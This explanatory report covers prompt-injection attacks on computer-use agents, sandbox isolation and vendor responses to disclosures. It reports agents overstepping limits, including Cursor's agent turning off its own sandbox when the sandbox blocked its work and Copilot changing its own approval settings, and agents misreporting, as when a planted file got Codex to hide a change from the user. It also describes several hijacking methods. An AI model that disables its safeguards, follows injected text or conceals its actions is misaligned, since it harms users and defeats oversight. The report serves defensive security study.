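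Seip and colleagues tested SA-CUA with two planning models, Qwen3.8-27B and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In 78 of the attack tasks, the attacker replaced a value the user needed with a malicious one of the same type, such as a lookalike of a colleague's email address. The table lists Qwen's results first, then Luna's.

| Test | Ordinary agent | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success: 65 adapted RedTeamCUA tasks | 46.2% / 38.5% | 0% / 0% |
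| Attack success: 78 replaced-value tasks | 43.6% / 38.5% | 0% / 0% |
| Attack success: 42 tasks from WASP, a web-agent benchmark | 4.8% / 7.1% | 0% / 0% |
| Completed without an attack: 36 desktop tasks from OSWorld | 58.3% / 58.3% | 30.6% / 38.9% |
| Completed without an attack: 99 web tasks | 90.9% / 91.9% | 50.5% / 49.5% |

No attack succeeded in any of the 185 tasks, though the true success rate on similar tasks could still be up to about 2%. The researchers placed the injections before each run, so the results don't cover an attacker who revises the text after it fails. The design offers some reassurance here, because rewording an injection won't help if the acting model never sees it, but that depends on reliable masking. In a check of 160 hand-labelled screens, SA-CUA didn't reveal any free text that an outsider could control.

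The cautious masking also hinders ordinary work. In the same check, SA-CUA hid between 56% and 77% of the trusted elements, depending on the kind of screen and the model that wrote the masking rules. Completion of the web tasks fell by almost half. In the paper's comparison of successful runs, on tasks that one or both systems could finish with Luna, SA-CUA used 7.5 times as many tokens as the ordinary agent, or 4.2 times as many with caching.

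Some of the lost tasks depend on information that SA-CUA can't check independently. If a user asks an agent to buy a laptop that meets a certain condition, the only evidence may be the seller's description. Seip and colleagues accept that such tasks require either asking the user or accepting a weaker guarantee. Users might consider a few such questions more carefully than hundreds of routine ones, but the study doesn't test this. SA-CUA also doesn't guarantee confidentiality, so the agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

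The benefit may be smaller for the strongest models. Seip and colleagues ran ten of their harder attacks against Claude models with Anthropic's default safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed every task, while Claude Sonnet 5 fell for two emails from lookalike addresses. Ten tasks are too few to show that Opus 5 is safe, since its true failure rate on similar attacks could be as high as 31%. But a developer using such a model must decide whether a stronger guarantee is worth losing a large share of the agent's ordinary work.

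## What a hijacked agent can reach from inside a virtual machine

If the model follows an injected instruction and no warning stops the attacker's program, the damage depends on the machine it runs on, so developers often give an agent a separate machine. But an agent needs files, accounts and a network connection to be useful, and a hijacked agent can misuse all of them.

### What a container and a virtual machine separate

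A container gives the programs inside it their own files, processes and network settings. But the very common Docker containers share the host's kernel, as Cloud Native Now's *Microsoft Introduces Execution Containers to Keep AI Agents in Check* notes. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls memory, files and hardware, so a flaw in it can let a program break out of the container and take over the host.

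A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. To escape, a program would need to exploit a flaw in the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machine) or in some channel between the machine and its host. NVIDIA recommends a standalone virtual machine for agents that work without human oversight, and considers local containers less effective.

Both can leave the same openings:

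- **The network.** Unless someone restricts it, a program inside can usually contact any public website, and sometimes other devices in the user's home or office.
- **Shared folders.** A program that changes a file in a shared folder changes the user's real file.
- **Stored keys.** Passwords and access keys saved inside are available to any program with the right permissions.
- **Signed-in accounts.** A browser that is logged in to the user's email opens the same mailbox from any machine.
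- **Results.** The user eventually takes the finished document or program out and opens it, so a tampered file can leave with the user's help.

### The same implant on three machines

If the agent in the forum example follows the planted reply, it starts an implant with the agent's permissions. The following three machines are examples of where the implant might be running, and each returns to a saved state after the task.

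The closed machine is a fresh virtual machine with no accounts and no shared folders. A filter outside it allows connections only to the forum and an official package library. The open machine is identical but can contact any site. The connected machine can also contact any site, and it has access to the user's shared work folder and a browser signed in to the user's email.

A download from the attacker's own server would fail on the closed machine, so for the comparison we assume the attacker got the implant in through a package from the permitted library.

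| The implant could | Closed machine | Open machine | Connected machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Installed programs and the task's files | The same | Also the work folder and the mailbox |
| Change | Anything the agent can change, including the results | The same | Also the user's real work files, emails and account settings |
| Contact | The forum and the package library | The attacker's server, other public sites and possibly the local network | The same, plus the user's contacts, in the user's name |
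| Keep after a reset | Only a tampered result that the user has taken out | The same, plus any data already sent to the attacker | Also altered work files, changed account settings and stolen login sessions |

The implant is almost useless on the closed machine, though the choice of permitted sites matters. It could read orders that the attacker had posted on the forum, but it probably couldn't reply without an account. Allowing a site that accepts uploads from anyone would be riskier than allowing a library the implant can only read.

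A virtual machine with open internet access protects the user better than it protects other people. The user has little to lose on it, but an attacker could use it to send spam or attack other sites from the user's internet connection.

Resetting the connected machine removes the implant but may not end the attack. If the implant left a malicious instruction file in the work folder, that file could hijack the next agent to work there, much as the AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder did. A stolen login session also keeps working until it expires or the user revokes it.

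All three machines could run the same model. Chen and colleagues argue that, in general, two ways of letting an agent act can look equally capable but differ greatly in blast radius and in how much the user can undo.

### Secrets on an isolated machine

A sandbox still exposes whatever is inside it. Rehberger made this point about OpenHands, but it applies to any isolated machine, and he writes on Embrace the Red that people who deploy agents often forget it. The machine may hold source code or an API key, which is a password that lets a program use an online service, often at the owner's expense.

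According to Anthropic, the program that calls Claude in its reference container runs alongside the desktop Claude controls, so the container needs an API key. The launch command that Willison used in 2024 put the user's key in the container and shared one folder from the host. Modal, a cloud computing company, publishes instructions for running the same desktop on its servers, which protects the user's laptop, but the key is still readable while the sandbox runs. An attacker who copied the key could use the account until the owner revoked the key, even if the container had already been deleted.

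A developer can keep the key out of the container by running the program that calls Claude outside it, because the desktop doesn't need the key. Source code is harder to protect, since a coding agent has to read the code it works on. Rehberger's warning therefore applies most to coding agents and much less to an agent that looks up public information on an empty machine.

Isolation still limits what an attacker can steal. An implant in a coding agent's virtual machine could steal one project, but on the user's desktop it could also steal everything else the user can open.

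### What the limits cost

A limit on outgoing connections works best when it is outside the agent's machine, where an implant can't turn it off. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, all traffic from Cowork's cloud sandbox passes through an external proxy that permits only listed destinations. The sandbox can't reach the user's private network.

The strictest setting is no network access, which is the default for Anthropic's Enterprise customers. This stops an implant in the sandbox from receiving commands, but it also stops the agent from downloading missing packages.

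A longer list of permitted sites makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker more sites to use. Pluto Security analyzed the Mac version of Cowork in March 2026, when the code still ran in a virtual machine on the user's computer. It found GitHub and two large package libraries, PyPI and npm, on the list. The proxy checked the name of each site but didn't decrypt what programs sent there. In principle, an implant could exchange data with an attacker's GitHub account while the proxy recorded only a connection to GitHub. Removing GitHub from the list would prevent this, but many programming tasks need it.

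Short-lived credentials reduce the value of what an implant can steal. Cowork's cloud sandbox holds only tokens for the current session, which expire within hours. Tokens for connected services such as email never enter the sandbox, because Anthropic's servers make the calls to those services. A hijacked agent could still request actions through the email connection during the session, so an attacker could misuse the account without the token. The drawback of short-lived credentials is that long jobs have to renew their access, and a person may sometimes have to sign in again.

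Resetting the virtual machine removes an implant, but it also removes the programs the agent installed, any unsaved work and much of the evidence of what happened. A user who wants to keep the work has to store it somewhere else, and malicious changes can survive there too. Anthropic saves Cowork's sessions and files to the user's account, and Cowork shares a memory with ordinary chats. Cowork's scheduled tasks run in the cloud even when the user's computer is off. Rehberger didn't test Cowork, but in March 2026 he kept control of other agents by planting recurring tasks. Resetting the machine alone wouldn't remove such tasks if the product stored them elsewhere.

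Isolation can also hide an attack from defenders. Anthropic warns companies that their endpoint security tools, which scan employees' computers for malware, can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine or its cloud sandbox. Field Effect traced the infection on its customer's Mac in April. The same malware inside a virtual machine would probably have done less damage, but it might have gone unnoticed.

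### Isolation in current products

The products differ in which of the agent's actions they isolate, and some isolate its commands but not its control of the screen.

| Product | Where it acts | What it can reach | Isolated by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's reference container | Container that the developer runs | The internet, unless the developer limits it, and one shared folder | Yes |
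| Claude Cowork, running code | Temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers | Permitted sites; connected folders and services through separate channels | Yes |
| Claude, using the screen | User's own desktop | Apps the user approves | No, and the user has to turn it on |
| OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent mode | OpenAI's servers | Websites, including any the user has signed in to | Yes |
| OpenAI's Codex, using the screen | User's own desktop | Desktop apps other than terminals | No |
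| Windows agent workspace | Separate account and session on the user's PC | Six personal folders, with permission, and apps installed for all users | Partly, and off by default as of December 2025 |

#### Claude Cowork

Until summer 2026, Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, as Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* describes. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026) reports that Cowork moved to Anthropic's servers in July. New desktop tasks on the Pro and Max plans have run there since 6 October, though some older tasks and business installations still run locally.

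Pluto Security found that approved folders appeared inside the local virtual machine, so an implant there could presumably have altered the user's files directly. In a cloud session, requests for local files go through the Claude Desktop app, which checks the user's permissions each time. An implant could read files that the agent had already brought into the sandbox, but it could not directly open folders on the user's computer.

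The agent can still request more access. Anthropic's *Desktop and filesystem access* says the agent can read, create and change files anywhere inside an attached folder. A user who attaches a folder made for one task therefore exposes much less than one who attaches all their documents.

Claude can also work in the user's own Chrome browser, outside the sandbox and with the user's logins. Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that isolation limits where Claude's code runs but not what Claude reads or does. The limits on outgoing connections don't cover Chrome, web search or MCP servers, which connect Claude to other tools. They also don't cover the tool that fetches web pages, though it can open only search results and addresses the user has shared.

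The sandbox could therefore block an implant's connection to the attacker and still let the hijacked agent type the same stolen data into a web page. Rehberger's attack on Operator stole data this way, without an implant.

According to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer in Cowork*, Claude first tries a direct connection to the service, then a browser, and controls the screen only as a last resort. There is no sandbox between Claude and the apps on the desktop. Anthropic blocks investment and cryptocurrency apps by default and doesn't offer screen control on its Team and Enterprise plans. Approving one app can also affect another, since a link that Claude clicks in an email app may open a browser the user never approved.

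A Cowork task can thus start in a sandbox and finish on the user's desktop. Cowork resembles the closed machine when it has no folders, browser or connected services and its network access is turned off. Connecting a work folder and Chrome makes it much more like the connected machine, although the sandbox hasn't changed.

#### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's hosted agents keep downloads off the user's computer but can still misuse any account the user signs in to there.

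When Codex works on the user's own desktop, only its shell commands run in a sandbox. An injected command might therefore run under tighter limits than a click on the screen, or looser ones if the user has relaxed the sandbox settings.

#### Windows

Microsoft's agent workspace gives each agent its own Windows account and desktop session. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes the workspace as more efficient than a full virtual machine while providing some isolation. Microsoft also warns that a prompt injection could lead to malware being installed.

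An implant running under the agent's account could reach the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders if the agent has access to them. Newer preview versions ask the user before granting that access. On most home computers, these folders hold much of what the user would want to protect.

Only an administrator can turn the workspace feature on, but doing so enables it for everyone who uses the computer.

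Microsoft has since built a more general system, Execution Containers, in which developers set an agent's limits and Windows enforces them. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) says the aim is for agents to work without "the full authority of the user's session". The system became generally available on 7 October, according to Exame's *Microsoft traz novas ferramentas de IA para o Windows* (2026), and Codex already supports it, while support from Anthropic is planned.

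Support alone doesn't confine an agent. Exame describes three modes: one blocks forbidden actions, another blocks and records them, and a permissive mode records them without blocking them. In permissive mode, an implant would run as if there were no container, although the record could help investigators afterwards.

The strength of the isolation also varies. The released version offers process containers, separate Windows sessions and Linux containers, while InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) lists small virtual machines as planned. In June, Microsoft listed website filtering as not yet supported on Windows, though developers could route traffic through a proxy. Without filtering or a proxy, a developer can't limit the agent to a short list of sites, as the closed machine does.

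Companies that want a separate computer for an agent can rent a cloud PC from Microsoft. The *Windows 365 for Agents documentation* describes PCs that start on demand and give each agent a managed identity. As with Cowork, how much an attacker could reach would still depend on which accounts and files the company connects.

### Weaknesses found so far

Pluto Security reported several security problems in Cowork to Anthropic but left them out of its March article, so outsiders can't tell whether any of them would have let a program escape the virtual machine.

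The findings it did publish are less serious. The main service inside the virtual machine ran with full administrative control and with standard protections turned off, so security depended almost entirely on the machine's isolation from the host. That choice is defensible for a disposable machine, because an attacker who takes it over gains little that lasts. It is harder to defend when the user's folders are attached to the machine.

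Pluto also found that records of the agent's work stayed on the Mac after the user deleted a session. Any program on the Mac could open these records, which could include the contents of files the agent had read. Malware that reached the Mac by another route could therefore have collected material from sessions the user thought were gone.

Microsoft disclosed a smaller cleanup problem in its agent workspace, where user profiles created for agents remained on some company computers after the conversation ended.

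Jones and colleagues' attack on Operator ran code inside OpenAI's container, but they didn't report breaking out of it. In Forever Security's test of Cursor, the agent turned off its sandbox when the sandbox blocked its work. This is more worrying than a technical flaw, because an attacker can manipulate an agent into disabling any sandbox it can turn off. Anthropic's external proxy avoids this problem, at least for traffic that passes through it.

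None of these published findings involves an escape from a virtual machine to its host. The more immediate danger to a user is what a hijacked agent can do through the folders, browser and accounts the user has deliberately connected.

### Which demonstrations isolation would have stopped

The following is inference from the published descriptions, since the researchers didn't run their attacks on these three machines.

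The closed machine would probably have stopped Rehberger's implants in the 2024 Claude test and the OpenHands test. His pages, programs and command-and-control server all used addresses that wouldn't be on the list. AI ClickFix would have failed for the same reason. Even if attackers had put the fake check on a permitted site, the command couldn't have fetched its script from Rehberger's server.

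NVIDIA's attacks would have got further against an allowlist that included GitHub, because the researchers stored their malicious program there and the agent could have downloaded and run it. The filter should still have blocked the remote shell, as it should have in Hall and Engelbrecht's attack on Claude Code.

Martin's attack needed no internet connection, so Claude could have deleted the file system on any of the three machines. A reset would have repaired the closed and open machines. On the connected machine, the deletion could have spread to the shared work folder, and the user would have needed a backup to restore it.

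The Operator attack depended on logged-in accounts, so it could have worked on the connected machine, but there would have been nothing to steal on the closed and open machines.

It is less clear whether the closed machine would have stopped Rehberger's 2026 attack, in which the agent itself took orders from his server. It would have cut the agent off only if the filter covered every tool the agent used to reach the web. A filter that covered only shell commands would still have let the agent reach the server through the browser.

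The open machine wouldn't have prevented any of the attacks that ran code, but it would have kept the attacker away from the user's own files and accounts, a large improvement over running the agent on the user's desktop.

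## How vendors classify and answer these reports

When a researcher shows that an agent can be hijacked, the vendor has to decide whether to treat the problem as a flaw to fix or a known risk that the user took. Vendors have responded to similar reports in very different ways, partly because the usual procedure for handling software flaws doesn't work well for prompt injection.

### The usual procedure

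Normally a researcher reports a flaw privately, and the vendor reproduces it to confirm it. A serious flaw gets an identifier in CVE, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and often a severity score from 0 to 10 under the CVSS standard. The vendor then releases a corrected version. If no fix appears, researchers usually wait about 90 days before publishing. Users can look up the identifier to check whether their version includes the fix.

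Developers often can't fix a hijacking by correcting a line of code, because the model chose its action after reading some text, and they can't trace that choice to one mistake.

The same injection can also work on one attempt and fail on another, so a failure may be due to a fix, a small change in wording or luck. A good patch for an ordinary bug, by contrast, makes the old attack fail every time. When Rehberger's tests of Operator set off OpenAI's injection detector, he waited a few days and tried again. He writes on Embrace The Red that the detector hadn't learned to recognise the attack and his retries often worked at first, but that he had also been refining the text.

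A hijacked agent usually acts within permissions that the user granted. A conventional exploit often breaks through a security boundary that the developer meant to enforce, whereas an agent may run an attacker's program using only the command-line access it was given.

Sometimes a report stalls before the vendor considers these questions. Rehberger reported the OpenHands attack on 13 March 2025 through the project's security page on GitHub. All Hands AI acknowledged the report on 30 March, after he had followed up twice, and didn't answer when he asked again in June. In July he told the company he would publish, and he did so on 10 August, 150 days after the report. Embrace The Red lists changes he thought the company could make, including a clearer warning, control over outgoing connections and a permission prompt before terminal commands. His timeline records no fix and no explanation for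 the lack of response.

### Documenting the risk and leaving it to the user

Anthropic's warning came before the first public attacks. When it released computer use on 22 October 2024, it put a big red "Caution" box in both the developer documentation and the instructions for its demonstration, as Willison noted. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)*, the documentation for that version, warned that Claude might follow commands found in content. It advised developers to isolate computer use in a virtual machine or container, limit the model to a list of permitted sites, have a person confirm consequential decisions, and inform users of the risks and get their consent.

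A few days later, Rehberger's implant exploited a weakness that Anthropic had already described. He called it "a fundamental design problem" in such agents and credited Anthropic with being transparent about it (Embrace The Red includes a picture of the warning).

Anthropic gave a similar answer in 2026 about a product for a wider audience. Claude Desktop Extensions are add-ons that connect Claude to other programs on the user's computer, and they run without a sandbox. *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, by the browser security company LayerX, describes a test in which a calendar entry contained instructions to fetch and run code. When the user asked Claude, in vague terms, to check recent events and deal with them, Claude passed the calendar's instructions to an extension that can run commands. LayerX says that no confirmation prompt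 appeared, and it rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10.

Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A spokesperson added that, for the attack to work, the victim must have intentionally installed the tools and allowed them to run without prompts.

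Both accounts could be true, since no prompt would appear if the user had already waived it. LayerX's report doesn't describe the permission settings, a serious gap because the argument largely depends on them. LayerX also assigned the score itself, and the 10,000 people in its report's title are active users of the extensions, not victims.

OpenAI gave a different reason for not acting on NVIDIA's report of an AGENTS.md attack on Codex. It acknowledged the report but, according to NVIDIA, concluded that the attack didn't significantly raise the risk beyond that of a malicious software library. That is a fair assessment of the break-in, but it doesn't address the fact that the planted file also got Codex to hide a change from the user.

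In *Markdown Is the New Executable*, Forever Security's researchers said that there was nothing to patch in the Downloads-folder case of October 2026. This was their own judgement, not a reply from OpenAI or Anthropic. Forever Security also sells monitoring, so it benefits if customers believe that no fix is coming.

### Improving the model without claiming a fix

Rehberger's demonstrations stopped working after his Operator report, so OpenAI changed something. It could have retrained the model, adjusted the detector or blocked his particular page, and he would have seen the same result in each case. He asked OpenAI to publish the detector's code or at least explain its approach, so others could evaluate it.

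Anthropic's 2026 documentation for computer use keeps the old warning almost word for word and adds that the company has trained Claude to resist injections and scans screenshots for them. Developers can ask Anthropic to turn the scanning off, for example when no person is available to answer Claude's questions. The documentation says the earlier precautions still matter with the scanning on.

With Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic also published figures for its Chrome extension. The original safeguards had cut an adaptive attacker's success rate against an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, only from 13.8% to 10.7%. The new ones cut it to 2.0%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate was a meaningful risk and that it wasn't claiming to have solved the problem.

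OpenAI has been just as open about the limits. In October 2025 it launched Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem". *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), a commentary that reproduces his statement, is sceptical about the training he described. It claims that OpenAI's earlier work training models to rank some instructions above others had no effect on attackers. That is probably too strong, since attack success rates against newer Claude models have fallen so far, but Claude is another company's model and most of the tests were that company's own.

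OpenAI's best-known statement followed on 22 December, in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). The post announced a security update and explained how the company had found the attacks behind it:

1. OpenAI trained a language model to attack the Atlas agent, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.
2. The attacking model proposes an injection, and a simulator shows how the agent would respond, including reasoning that OpenAI doesn't reveal to outsiders.
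3. The attacking model revises the injection and tries it again, several times if necessary, before settling on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent against the attacks that work and uses the records to improve its other safeguards.

In one attack found this way, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI retrained the agent and released the new version to all Atlas users.

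The post then says that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Earlier, it explains that the nature of the problem makes it difficult to guarantee that an attack will fail every time. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported the statement and cited experts who called the risk "a feature not a bug".

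OpenAI promises in the post to keep making attacks harder and more expensive, although the sentence on its own can sound as though the company had given up. The post discusses injection in general and doesn't say that a particular report is not worth fixing. Its examples are emails, payments and cloud files in a browser, not programs running on a desktop.

The update is hard to assess from outside because OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the retraining. In the same announcement, OpenAI left some of the remaining risk to users by advising them to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and avoid giving the agent broad instructions.

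### Repairing a defect in the product

Some hijackings also depend on mistakes in the ordinary software around the model, and vendors have fixed several of these. In 2025 Rehberger found that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, could change its own settings without the user's approval. An injection in a code comment could make it turn on automatic approval and then run commands without asking the user. Microsoft patched this flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-53773, in August 2025. A repair like this only has to stop the agent from changing the setting by itself, so it doesn't depend on the model recognising injections.

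Anthropic has similarly fixed flaws that the security company Check Point found in Claude Code. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that opening a malicious project could run an attacker's command or start a malicious add-on without a warning. Another flaw could send the developer's session through the attacker's server and expose login details. Two of the flaws have identifiers, CVE-2025-59536 and CVE-2026-21852.

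Forever Security's attack on Claude Code from the Downloads folder harmed the victim in much the same way as the last of those flaws. In this attack, however, a text file led Claude Code to make the change itself, and the researchers saw nothing to patch.

A fix also tends to close one route of attack and leave others open. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic had issued three patches in six months for attacks through configuration files. The AI Now Institute's attack avoided all three by using an ordinary README, the introductory text file in nearly every project. The README didn't trigger a trust warning.

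Even vendors can't always tell a defect from an accepted risk. In 2026 Forever Security tested the browsers built into five coding products and found a weakness in each. In Claude Desktop, VS Code and Codex, a malicious file in a project could read files elsewhere on the computer after the developer clicked a link to it. Anthropic and Microsoft declined the reports because the developer had already agreed to trust the project folder. Yet Anthropic accepted a report that Noma Security filed on 24 July, a day after Forever Security's. Help Net Security's article doesn't explain why, but the second report may have contained better evidence. The article lists only Codex and VS Code as still unfixed on 29 October, which implies that Anthropic has repaired Claude Desktop.

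The vendors' objection has some merit. A developer who trusts a project will often let the agent run its code, and malicious code could read the same files without a browser. But Claude Desktop and VS Code were already supposed to confine such a page to its project folder, and the attack bypassed that limit. When a limit the vendor built fails, that looks like an ordinary defect. The case for calling it a defect is weaker for Codex, which had no such limit.

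### Whose risk is it?

Vendors who treat hijacking as an accepted risk can fairly say that nobody knows a complete remedy. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, they could never clear their list of open flaws, and users could no longer take a vulnerability identifier as a sign to look for a fixed version. Anthropic also recommended isolation from the start. It asks people to be as careful with the servers behind its extensions as with other third-party software, and users themselves choose whether to let such a tool run commands without approval prompts.

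The comparison with third-party software is weak because a user can find out who made an extension before installing it, but can't inspect a calendar entry that a stranger will write later. In LayerX's test, a calendar connection and a tool for running commands each had an obvious use, and the danger came from Claude combining them, which many users wouldn't have foreseen. LayerX's Roy Paz wants a "shared responsibility" model that makes clear who has to secure each part.

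Vendors also choose the defaults. Anthropic's 2024 documentation recommended a virtual machine, but Cowork controls the screen outside one, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) reports that since September 2026, Claude Code has read AGENTS.md files in folders that have no Claude instruction file. This is convenient for developers who use several agents, but a planted file written for Codex can now reach Claude Code too.

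Anthropic can reply that screen control is off by default, and that an agent confined to an empty machine can't do much of what people want. Extra permission prompts might not help, since people approve so many of them.

Those are good answers to a demand that agents never be fooled, but LayerX asked only that the user explicitly consent, at least once, before calendar text could reach a tool that runs commands. Ordinary software can enforce that rule however the model interprets the text, so the lack of a complete remedy for injection is no reason to reject it. Anthropic would presumably say that the user consented by letting the tool run without approval prompts. But users who give that permission are probably thinking of their own requests, and it is a stretch to apply their consent to a stranger's.

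The severity of the outcome also matters. If a bug in a conventional calendar app let a calendar entry run a program, few people would accept a warning in the manual as an adequate response. Vendors can reasonably say that a language model is different, but the difference explains only why the model followed the attacker's instructions. The code still had to pass through software that the vendor controls.

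### Changes that outsiders can check

The table sets each vendor's response beside what someone outside the company can verify.

| Date | Report | Vendor's response | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Rehberger: implant on Claude Computer Use | Anthropic had documented the risk; it later added training and scanning | Wording of the 2024 and 2026 documentation |
| February 2025 | Rehberger: data theft through Operator | OpenAI made an unexplained change | His demonstrations stopped working |
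| March 2025 | Rehberger: implant on OpenHands | Acknowledged, then no reply | No change recorded by August |
| August 2025 | Rehberger: Copilot changes its own settings | Microsoft patched it | Identifier and patch |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's own attacks on Atlas | Retrained model for all users | OpenAI's statement only |
| February 2026 | LayerX: calendar entry runs code | Anthropic declined | No change reported |
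| April 2026 | NVIDIA: planted AGENTS.md in Codex | OpenAI saw no significant added risk | No change reported |
| 2026 | Check Point: Claude Code project files | Anthropic repaired the flaws | Identifiers and patches |
| July 2026 | Forever Security: VS Code and Codex read other files | Microsoft declined; OpenAI hadn't replied | Both unfixed on 29 October |
| September 2026 | Forever Security: web page runs code through Cursor | Patched on 1 October, without a reply | Dated fix |
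| October 2026 | Forever Security: Copilot's browser shows a false address | GitHub fixed it before receiving a report | Version 1.1.29 |
| October 2026 | Forever Security: AGENTS.md in Downloads | Researchers asked for no patch | No repair to check |

The clearest repairs are all in the software around the model, because a user can check a version number and a researcher can test whether a setting still changes without approval. OpenAI made another repair of this kind when it tightened Operator's sandbox after Jones and colleagues' report. Changes to the model can matter more, because they may stop attacks that nobody has reported yet, but to judge them outsiders usually have to rely on the vendor's figures or repeat the tests.

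A fix doesn't prove that a report caused it. GitHub had repaired the false address before Forever Security filed anything. Cursor's patch came three weeks after the company's report and probably resulted from it, but Cursor never said so. The Cursor case also shows that a vendor can ignore a researcher and still fix the flaw. Silence is harder to excuse when the flaw stays open, as it did after the Codex browser report. OpenAI received that report on 27 July and had neither replied nor fixed the flaw 94 days later, although its page on prompt injection lists a bug bounty, which pays researchers for finding weaknesses, among the ways it protects users.

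The public record may make vendors look less responsive than they are, because it comes mostly from the people who filed the reports. Flaws that vendors fix without a public write-up are missing from it. Several of the reporters also sell security products, and a vendor's refusal makes a better story for them than a fast fix.

Some weaknesses involve more than one vendor's product. Rehberger showed that GitHub Copilot and Claude Code could each change the other's settings, removing its restrictions without a person's approval. He found it hard to get this fixed because vendors typically look only at their own agent.
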